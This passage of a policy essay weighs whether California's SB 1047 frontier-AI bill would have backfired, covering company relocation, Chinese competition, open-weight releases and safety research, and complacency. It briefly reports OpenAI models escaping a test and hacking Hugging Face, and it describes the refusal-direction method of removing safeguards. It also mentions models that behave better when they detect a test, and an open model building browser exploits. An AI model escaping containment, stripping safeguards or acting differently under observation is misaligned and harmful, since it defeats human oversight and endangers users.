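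Companies might have treated California the same way, holding back some models while their lawyers studied the rules. Residents and businesses would have gone without those models in the meantime, which supports a jeopardy claim. The danger would have changed little, since someone in Sacramento who wanted help with a weapon could have made their connection appear to come from Nevada. The European figures also can't show whether rules drive companies out of the place where they are based, because all four companies counted are based in the United States.

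### Britain's cars and Cambridge's biotechnology

Britain's Red Flag Acts are a well-known warning about regulating a new industry too early. The 1865 act required a person on foot to carry a red flag at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines, which weighed up to 14 tons, scared horses and had already caused fatal accidents, but the same rules later applied to motor cars weighing about one ton. In 1896, Parliament repealed the flag requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

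Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats the acts as a possible case of regulation that did more harm than the danger it addressed. Lindsey reports a common view that they made Britain lose its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States. But he says in a footnote that proving this view is beyond the article's scope, and that his argument requires only that people held it. Hirschman's experience with Colombia's land reform is a reason to be careful with a story that people repeat this readily. German inventors introduced the petrol car in the 1880s, so Britain might have fallen behind even without the acts.

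The acts also made a car almost useless on British roads, whoever had built it, so manufacturers had no home market. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let customers use a released model much as they liked. If Britain did lose its car industry because of the acts, that was a large loss but not a perverse effect. Parliament wanted to prevent accidents on British roads, and having fewer and slower cars presumably did prevent some.

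One member of Parliament did suggest in the 1865 debate that the law would backfire. He suspected that engines travelling at two miles an hour in London would obstruct traffic more than engines travelling at ten.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was early to regulate work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and became a center of the biotechnology industry. In 1976 its city council suspended all such work for three months. A 1977 ordinance then banned the experiments that needed the highest level of containment, made federal research guidelines binding and created a local biohazards committee. The city's health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

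Some work did go elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found Biogen, feared delays and carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. Cities within California also differed in their attitudes, and Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared other communities would demand regulation.

Yet when Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, even though one of its investors had warned it about the local committee. Scheffler found two reasons in the company's internal documents. Its American advisers thought a laboratory had to be close to MIT or Harvard, and Biogen expected more uncertainty in neighboring cities that had not yet debated the issue. Biogen's inquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and the company then helped the city revise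 them.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. The city refused a permit and appeared ready to consider a complete ban, and the company gave up on the site. It then opened a laboratory in Boston, which led to a new dispute over regulation there, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also argues that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, ended up anchoring the industry there. The ordinance's effect is hard to separate from that of the universities, which MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) names as another reason for companies to settle in Cambridge. The city's industry might have grown as fast or faster without the rules, and in 1982 The New York Times attributed the industry's rapid early growth in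 California to looser regulation. But the case shows that strict local rules need not drive out an industry with strong reasons to stay, and California's concentration of researchers and investors gives AI companies a similar reason.

SB 1047 would have offered developers less of the certainty that Biogen valued. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full permit review every year because it wanted to know that it could keep using a building it had paid for. Under SB 1047, no agency would have approved a model in advance, and a developer might have learned only in court whether it had taken reasonable care.

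### What has happened since SB 53 took effect?

California's largest AI developers have stayed in the state since its AI safety law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google is in Mountain View and Meta is in Menlo Park. Elon Musk's xAI is a partial exception, because it became part of SpaceX, a Texas-based company, in February 2026. But Musk had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in July 2024, citing a California law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity, and he publicly supported SB 1047 a month later.

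California startups raised 46.9 percent of US venture capital in 2023, 54.2 percent in 2024 and 62 percent in 2025, according to Axios (2026). By August 2026 they had raised about $366 billion that year, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined, according to Foley's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom*. That puts the state's share above 75 percent. California already had 80 percent of funding for AI startups in 2025, before the law, according to Crunchbase figures that appeared on CryptoRank.

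These figures make it very unlikely that AI investment has left on a broad scale, but they reflect a few enormous deals. California's share of venture deals by number barely changed, from 31.7 percent in 2024 to 31.5 percent in 2025. The totals also assign investment to the place where a company has its headquarters, even if the company spends the money elsewhere. When OpenAI raises money in San Francisco and spends it on a data center in Texas, the investment counts as Californian.

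AI jobs are much less concentrated in California than AI investment is. California had 15.7 percent of US job postings for AI skills in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, and Texas was second with 8.8 percent. Engineers could therefore gradually move to other states while California's share of investment kept rising.

There are some signs that smaller companies and investors are spreading out:

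- The number of AI startups has become less concentrated, although more than 70 percent of AI venture funding in North America still goes to the Bay Area, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).
- Austin rose to third place among US metropolitan areas for pre-seed funding, the earliest stage of investment, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted*.
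- More new venture fund managers closed funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years, according to Robbins (2026), in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge*.

None of this is good evidence against SB 53. The law puts few duties on young companies and none on venture funds. Pre-seed figures also vary widely from year to year. In San Diego, which is under the same state law as San Francisco, the total rose from $11.7 million to $60.1 million in a year.

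People who gave a reason for leaving California in 2026, or for considering it, often cited tax. IBTimes UK's *The Exodus Continues* (2026) describes business owners reacting to Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. Sexton's *Zuckerberg Makes a Deal With Meta to Stay in California* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg reached a deal with Meta that let him keep control of the company and stay in the state amid concerns about the same tax.

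In August, after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Companies may have several motives for asking for regulation, but companies preparing to leave because of it would not make these requests.

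### Why the record is a weak test

California's rising share of investment doesn't prove that SB 53 had no effect on location, because during an AI boom the state might have attracted even more without the law. If its share would have reached 80 percent without the law but only reached 76 percent with it, the law would have driven some investment away even in a record year.

Factors other than safety laws could also push AI development out of California or keep it there. A wealth tax gives founders a reason to leave regardless of the state's AI laws. Cheap land and electricity draw data centers to places such as Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee, so a training run outside California may have nothing to do with safety rules. Federal policy can matter more than state law. In 2026, as GovAI notes, US export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its models, a greater disruption than anything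 SB 53 requires.

SB 53 is also a much lighter law than SB 1047, and it gives companies almost no reason to move, since large developers based elsewhere have the same duties if they do business in California. Both Wiener and a moderate critic of SB 1047 would therefore have expected no exodus. The lack of one is, however, evidence against the view that any state law on frontier models would drive AI companies out of Silicon Valley. A better test may come from proposals that California unveiled in November 2026, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

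### Would China have gained?

The claim that the United States would have lost ground to China is more serious than the relocation claim because it doesn't require any company to move. If SB 1047 had slowed American developers, Chinese developers could have gained customers and influence. A federal law, which OpenAI preferred, would have prevented companies from seeking out states with weaker rules, but it would not have solved the problem of Chinese competition.

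Unlike SB 1047, China's AI rules require something close to government approval before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 15, 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and in practice it can't launch without their acceptance. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should test a model with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 and have people check a sample of at least 1,000 answers. Of those, 90 percent must be acceptable. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

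However, the Chinese rules mostly address different dangers. They require content to reflect "core socialist values", and they also cover discrimination, privacy and false information. A model could satisfy them by refusing to discuss Taiwan and still have weak safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to much research and internal use. China does regulate AI, but its regulation is not a good reason to assume that a Chinese model carries as little risk of the critical harms in SB 1047 as an American one.

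SB 1047 itself could have done little about Chinese models. California would have struggled to enforce a judgment against a company with no property in the United States, and some capable models would have fallen below the bill's thresholds. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 3 percent of the threshold of 10^26 operations to train, according to an estimate cited in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. On one test of general capability, it still outscored models that had been at the frontier a few months earlier.

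Whether the bill would have helped such rivals depends mainly on how much it would have delayed American developers. Suppose they were six months ahead and the bill's tests and paperwork delayed each release by two weeks. If the delays did not add up from one model to the next, the lead would shrink to five and a half months. If each delay also pushed back the next model, and companies produced two generations a year, the lead would disappear in about six years. Developers can run many safety tests while they finish a model, so the first case seems more likely for a bill like SB 1047. A court order could have delayed a leading model for much longer, such as a year, but the bill allowed one only if the attorney general convinced a judge that the developer had broken the law.

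## Would fewer open models have been released, and would safety research have suffered?

SB 1047 could also have led companies that would otherwise have published their models' weights to keep them on their own servers and sell access instead. The argument that this would have made AI more dangerous is that legal exposure would have made developers withhold weights, outside researchers would then have lost access to the models, and knowledge about safety would have grown more slowly as a result.

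Critics could be right about every step and the loss of safety research could still be small, because the effect can shrink at each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bill led developers to withhold 40 percent of the open-weight models above its threshold, that 20 percent of the safety research that needs weights relied on models that large, and that half of the affected work could not move to another model. The loss would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4 percent of the safety research that needs weights.

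### How did the bill treat open-weight models?

Nathan Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the final text treated large developers the same whether their models were open or closed, except that the shutdown duty was easier on those with open models. But the same duty can be harder to meet for a developer that publishes its weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

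How much this mattered depended on whether a duty covered copies running on other people's machines, which varied from duty to duty in the bill's final text.

| Duty | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | No | |
| Protection against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Probably not | "Reasonable" protections, suited to the risk |
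| Testing | Yes, including the effects of later modification | Reasonable care |
| Safeguards against critical harm | Yes | Reasonable care |
| Tracing harm back to the model | Yes | Only "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Applied only if the risk was "unreasonable" |

The shutdown duty was originally the greatest threat to open releases. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor who defended the bill, wrote in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II* that the original clause was incompatible with open models, because a developer can't switch off a file on someone else's computer. Legislators then limited the clause to machines and models that the developer controlled. Werbach thought this change and the $10 million threshold for people who modify a model made the conditions reasonable. He agreed with critics that open weights improve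 safety by letting more people work on a model. But his reply covered the shutdown duty and not the duty to take care over derivative models, which was harder for an open developer to meet.

Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply retrain it, as Howard's Qwen example showed, and this can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Understanding AI concluded that Meta might be able to comply only by withholding its models' weights, and reported that some supporters thought the bill should work that way.

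Calvin described a hypothetical case in which Meta's tests show that a future Llama model could easily break into critical infrastructure, and Meta trains it to refuse such requests. Someone then spends very little to remove the refusals and uses the model to cause a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, since it could have foreseen this. He acknowledged that people object to this view in good faith, and that closed models' safeguards fail too.

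The example suggests that Understanding AI's conclusion holds only for some models. If a model can't give much help with a weapon or a large cyberattack even after someone removes its refusals, publishing it creates little risk of a critical harm, and the bill would have allowed its release. If the model can give such help, a safeguard that a stranger can remove cheaply would hardly amount to reasonable care. The developer would have had to keep the weights private or train the model without the dangerous ability.

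A developer can test how dangerous its model could become if others modified it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of the level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. SB 1047 would have required tests that took later modification into account, so this is some evidence that a developer of open models could have met that requirement.

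### How much would legal exposure have discouraged developers?

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which develops open image models, made the fullest case that developers would have stopped publishing weights. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024), he argued that the bill would have required developers to do the impossible by guaranteeing that a model could not cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying it. He compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

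Brooks overstated these duties. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the sentence that created the tracing duty also qualified it. The $500 million figure was part of the definition of critical harm, which did not cover one of his examples, ordinary fraud through a messaging app. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's work did not cause or materially enable. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges applying that exclusion would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's model.

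His point about uncertainty is stronger. Brooks noted that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant, and only at trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to gain $50 million by publishing a model's weights, but a court could order it to pay $1 billion if someone used the model to cause a disaster. If the company puts the chance of having to pay at 1 percent, the expected cost is $10 million and it publishes. If vague wording leads its lawyers to put the chance at 10 percent, the expected cost is $100 million and it keeps the weights private, although the model is no more dangerous.

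The bill would have added only part of this legal risk. Calvin argued that a company could already be sued for negligence if its carelessness contributed to a catastrophe, and that the disclaimer in an open-source license binds the person who accepts the license but not third parties harmed by the model. If he was right, Meta released Llama 3.1 despite already facing much of the risk. SB 1047 would have added penalties, given a named official the power to sue, and allowed injunctions before any harm occurred. An injunction would have threatened open developers mainly before release, since a court can close a download page but can't recall the copies people have already made.

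It is unclear how courts would have applied the bill to cheaply modified copies. A developer could have argued that it had no duties concerning them, since the definition of a derivative model, read literally, left them out. But the attorney general could have replied that the original model had still "materially enabled" any harm done with a copy, so a cautious legal department would probably not have relied on the omission.

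### What did the amendments change?

The two best-known letters on behalf of open developers objected to wording that was later removed. The June coalition letter that R Street published began by objecting to the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid many duties by establishing, before training, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The coalition said this amounted to guaranteeing that nobody could misuse the model. It also objected to criminal liability and to fees for a new regulator.

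None of these provisions reached the governor. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that removed the exemption, and the August amendments took out the perjury penalty and the regulator. The coalition's more general argument, which did not depend on the provisions, was that liability for other people's misuse was incompatible with how programmers have shared open-source software for decades.

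Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on August 8, a week before he announced his main amendments. They asked the legislature to define "reasonable assurance", because the bill said only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. They thought the proposed regulator had too much freedom to decide which models to cover. They also wanted a broader definition of an open-source model, since many developers publish weights with legal limits on their use.

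The amendments dropped both the phrase and the planned regulator, although a state agency could still have changed the compute thresholds. The final text did not define open-source models. The organizations had also said that developers could not certify that tests were sufficient for derivative models, and compared an open-weight model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The amendments eased this problem, because reasonable care doesn't require a promise about the outcome. Developers would still have had to consider what strangers might do with their models.

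The word processor comparison leaves out how much the product contributes to the crime. A criminal can write the same ransom note by hand, and under the bill's final text, a developer would rarely have been responsible for that kind of help. A model that gives a novice the skills of an expert attacker contributes much more.

The final version of the bill would have put little pressure on developers to withhold models that tests showed to be fairly harmless, and strong pressure to withhold those shown to be dangerous. Its effect is hardest to predict for models between these extremes, where a developer can't tell how a court would rule.

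### What can researchers do only with the weights?

A researcher who pays for access to a closed model can send it text and read its replies. That is enough to study how the model behaves, for instance whether it gives dangerous advice or lies when it has something to gain. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, but the companies control what customers can train it to do.

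A researcher who has a model's weights can run it on their own computer and examine how it produces an answer. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through dozens of layers. The researcher can record the activations at every layer, change them partway through, and see how the answer changes. They can also retrain the model without anyone's permission and keep an identical copy for other researchers to check, even after the developer has moved on to a newer version.

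A 2024 experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues shows why this matters. They recorded models' activations on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one set's average from the other's to get a direction in the space of activations. Removing that direction while a model was running mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The result held in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

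No one could have done this experiment just by exchanging text with a closed model. Researchers learned from it that refusal training can be shallow, which is useful to anyone trying to build better safeguards. But it also gave people who want to remove safeguards a cheap way to do so without retraining the model.

A developer's own staff can still do this kind of research on a closed model, because they have the weights. Anthropic, for example, studies the internal workings of its closed Claude models. But employees can't easily publish findings that embarrass their employer, and the company chooses which outside researchers get access.

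SB 1047's audits and test records would have replaced some of what researchers lost. A company could also have let selected researchers examine a dangerous model privately, because the bill allowed use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. CalCompute, which Mozilla and its co-signers praised in their letter to Wiener, would have helped academics run large models if the legislature had funded it. But none of this would have let a graduate student freely study the inner workings of a frontier model.

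### Would models below the threshold have been enough?

Researchers do much of their work on models far smaller than SB 1047 would have covered. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, listed the open models that matter most for research in a guest lecture on AI safety at Harvard (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). A common estimate of the compute used to train a conventional language model is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The results below apply this estimate to developers' published figures for four models on his list.

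| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of SB 1047's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, largest version | April 2023 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2, largest version | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
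| Qwen2.5, largest version | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 8% |

The bill would not have applied to any of these. Cost is one reason researchers favor smaller models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of its capability index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. A university group with one graphics processor could not have run the largest open models even if every company had published its weights.

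Smaller models are not good substitutes for every purpose, because some worrying behavior depends on ability. For example, only a model capable enough to tell a test from real use can recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. To study what this behavior looks like inside a model, researchers need a model that shows it.

The table also gives some support to the coalition's prediction that the bill would phase out open models near the frontier. Meta's largest open model went from 0.8 percent of the threshold to 38 percent in a year, and another increase by the same factor would have taken it far past the threshold. Calvin expected the effect on open models to be milder than critics feared, because falling prices and better algorithms would keep improving the best model the bill didn't cover.

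Later models support his view so far. Training DeepSeek R1 took about 3 percent of the threshold, yet the model was only 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out in January 2025, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters for the model, of which 42 billion are active at a time. On the same estimate, such a model would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations, around 25 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Later stages of training add operations, so this doesn't prove that Muse Spark Open would have been exempt, but the bill might well not have covered it, even though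 Meta called it the country's most capable open-weight model.

### What happened to open releases without the law?

American companies published fewer leading open-weight models after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, even though the bill never took effect. Lambert's timeline of key releases has seven entries before the veto, four from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and one from China's DeepSeek. It has eleven between the veto and August 2026, all Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. The timeline reflects one specialist's judgment of which models mattered, but the change is too large for that judgment to explain.

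Meta changed course most visibly. It kept the first models in its new Muse series closed, then published the small Glimmer model in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open on October 15. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, calls the October release a reversal, but it was only a partial one because Meta kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, to itself. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1.

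Raschka measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
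| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 4, 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 1, 2026 | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months. Using a different measure, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Open models may therefore be further behind in real ability than their scores on public tests suggest. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

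Outside researchers had lost very little access by late 2026. If every American company had withheld its open weights, the best open-weight model in the world would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Researchers had already switched to Alibaba's Qwen, which accounts for every entry from September 2024 onward in Lambert's list of open-weight models used for research. In July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the leading models, open research depended heavily on one American company, as the critics said, but this changed within months.

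Relying on Chinese models has drawbacks. It gives American developers less influence over what researchers study, and some institutions can't or won't use Chinese software. These drawbacks affect competition and national security more than the amount of safety research, so they belong to a jeopardy claim.

### Why did American companies become less open?

Commercial interests explain part of the retreat. Lambert mentions a standard business reason for giving a product away: a company gains when something its customers need alongside its main product becomes cheap. Free AI models suited Meta while it earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models. That reason weakens once a company spends far more on training and wants customers to pay for the model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert describes the long-term future of open models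 as more a question of economics than of ability.

Meta also generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, according to its AI chief, Alexandr Wang (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If developers become more cautious as their models become more dangerous, they will withhold some of the models that SB 1047 would have discouraged them from releasing, and the bill would have added less to the trend toward closed models.

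American open releases declined even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Within two years of the veto, Meta had closed its best models and Chinese developers had taken the lead. If he had signed the bill, comparing the years before and after would have seemed to prove the critics right, but blaming the law for these changes would have been at least partly wrong.

The same history can't show what effect the bill would have had. It might have made no difference, because companies were closing their best models anyway, or it might have prevented the return to open weights in 2026, if Meta's or Amazon's lawyers had thought the risk too great. Telling which would require knowing whether the bill covered Muse Spark Open and Ergo, what the companies' tests of modified versions had found, and how courts had interpreted reasonable care by then. The threat of regulation may also have affected companies'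 decisions even without a law in force.

SB 53 provides a weaker test of how SB 1047 would have affected open releases. Wang gave two reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, and neither concerned the law. Nine months after SB 53 took effect, Meta released Muse Spark Open and said the model had received extra safety training and met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, so Meta was able to release an open model while using the kind of process the law requires. But SB 53 lacks SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on risky releases, the two provisions that worried open developers most.

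Other governments have tried to protect open models through exemptions. Kitson explains that the EU's AI Act excuses truly open-source models from some documentation unless they pose systemic risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House planned to leave lower-cost open models out of its voluntary vetting of advanced AI. An exemption removes the legal reason to withhold weights, but it also removes a check on models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

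### Does the research outweigh the misuse?

Fewer open-weight models would also have meant fewer opportunities for misuse, and evidence of those opportunities has grown since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to develop attacks on browsers that had not yet received them, and the attacks worked on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

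Browser attacks are far less serious than the critical harms in SB 1047, and defenders can use the same ability to learn which fixes are most urgent. Closed models can do such work too, but their developers can notice the misuse and block the customer, while nobody can stop a person who runs GLM-5.3 at home. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch's measure of hacking ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

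In 2024 the federal government advised monitoring open models instead of restricting them, and Zoe Lofgren cited that advice against SB 1047 in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published. The advice was a reasonable reading of the evidence about the models of the time. It is weaker evidence about the models SB 1047 would have covered, because the bill would have applied only to models more costly than any that then existed.

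Whether withholding weights would have made AI more dangerous depends on which models developers withheld. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies planned to publish ten models above the threshold and that two of them could help someone cause a catastrophe. If the companies withheld only those two, the bill would have prevented the misuse and researchers would have kept the other eight. If vague wording led the companies to withhold all ten, the bill would have prevented no more misuse, but researchers would have lost the eight harmless models. A critic who claims the bill would have made AI more dangerous would have to show that the research lost in the second case would have prevented more deaths than the two dangerous models would have caused.

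It would be hard to show whether the research benefits of open models outweigh the harm from misuse, because the two occur on different timescales. A finding about how a model works internally reduces danger only if developers learn to use it, but it may then protect people from many later models. A published model can be misused the same day, and for as long as anyone keeps a copy. People who expect one dangerous release to cause a catastrophe will give more weight to misuse, while those who think AI will stay dangerous until scientists understand it will give more weight to research.

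Because Chinese companies also release open models, a rule that reached only American developers would have prevented little misuse and hindered little safety research. By December 2026, anyone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model, or use one for safety research, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever American companies did. Such a rule would have been closer to futile than to counterproductive. The bill's effect on open models, good or bad, would have been larger if American companies had still led the field, as Meta nearly did in the summer when the legislature was debating the bill.

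## Could the rules have made developers less careful?

If a law makes AI developers less careful, it directly increases the danger, regardless of its effects on competition, where developers locate, or open models. People could relax because they feel protected, or the rules could give developers a reason to change how they train or test models, or what they promise.

### Would the bill have created a false sense of security?

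In his veto message, Newsom warned that the bill could create a false sense of security because it would not cover smaller but equally dangerous models. That objection starts as a futility claim, and it becomes a perversity claim only if the law makes people less careful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that large models carry a risk of 60 and small ones a risk of 40, for a total of 100. If the law cuts the risk from large models to 40, the total falls to 80. The law would then backfire only if people's sense of safety raised the risk from small models by more than half, from 40 to over 60.

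*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* gives an extreme example of what Newsom feared: a model smaller than GPT-3, trained only on what is needed to build a nuclear or biological weapon. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3 percent of the bill's threshold (the article mistakenly gives 3 percent). Nathan Calvin answered that no regulatory approach can reach very small, specialized models. The article's next question is whether it makes sense to regulate large models on safety grounds. It does if large models add dangers of their own, and so far the most advanced abilities have tended to appear in them first. The first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking was Astra, its newest general-purpose model.

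Supporters of the bill also questioned the alternatives Newsom was comparing it with. Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to CIO Dive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argued that regulating uses instead would let companies build dangerous systems unsafely, and that there would be no way to enforce the limits on what people then did with them.

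SB 53 provides some evidence on whether a law makes people complacent. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the law as too weak, and says that a similar one would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". When Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked Newsom's office about the veto after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. So officials can use a weak law to deflect criticism, but that doesn't show that anyone took fewer precautions. While SB 53 was in force, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies still signed a letter calling for slower development, and members of Congress still demanded OpenAI's records.

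A more specific risk is that employees who believe the publicity about a law could report problems and then find that it doesn't protect them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law mainly protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 covered a wider group, so this objection applies much less to it.

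### Which provisions could developers have exploited?

A developer that wanted to do as little as possible could train just below a threshold, write a framework too vague to violate, or avoid tests that might produce damaging results. Both California texts leave some room for each of these tactics but also contain provisions that discourage them.

| Response | What invites it | What counters it in SB 1047 | What counters it in SB 53 |
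|---|---|---|---|
| Training just below a threshold | A fixed line at 10^26 operations | An agency could change the operations count, but not the $100 million cost test | Later fine-tuning counts toward the total; the state recommends updates every year |
| Writing a vague framework | Legal consequences for breaking one's own promises | The protocol had to be detailed enough for outsiders to check, and courts could judge its quality | A list of required topics and a ban on misleading statements |
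| Avoiding tests | Results that the state could use against the developer | Compulsory testing before release, records that allow replication, yearly audits | The developer must carry out the tests that its own framework promises |

### Would developers have trained just below the threshold?

SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1 percent below the bill's computing threshold, even though that model would have been about as dangerous as one just above the threshold.

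Economists have found this kind of avoidance in France, where many labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold. When demand for their exports rises, firms in that range also increase their innovation less than others, presumably because growing would bring them under the rules. Using a model of the economy, they estimated that the rules reduce total innovation by a little over 5 percent. They also found that the loss is in small improvements rather than major inventions.

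The French study shows that firms will give up some growth to stay below a legal threshold. The harm it measures is lost innovation, so for AI it supports a jeopardy claim better than a perversity claim. It also suggests that firms mostly do this when they are near the threshold. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations might give up about 5 percent of its computing to save that money. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to give up 90 percent, and would probably fall behind its competitors.

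A developer that stays below the threshold avoids the safeguards, but the law doesn't make it any less careful. Avoidance therefore reduces the law's benefit without adding to the danger. The law could backfire if the threshold led researchers to find ways of building dangerous models with less computing, since more people could then afford to build them. But developers already have a much stronger reason to look for such methods. One that saves 10 percent of the computing on a $1 billion training run is worth $100 million, 20 times the assumed compliance cost.

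An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the operations threshold, so developers could not have escaped the rules just by using less computing. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024, after technology companies and trade associations objected, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. Opponents therefore helped create a weakness that others then criticized.

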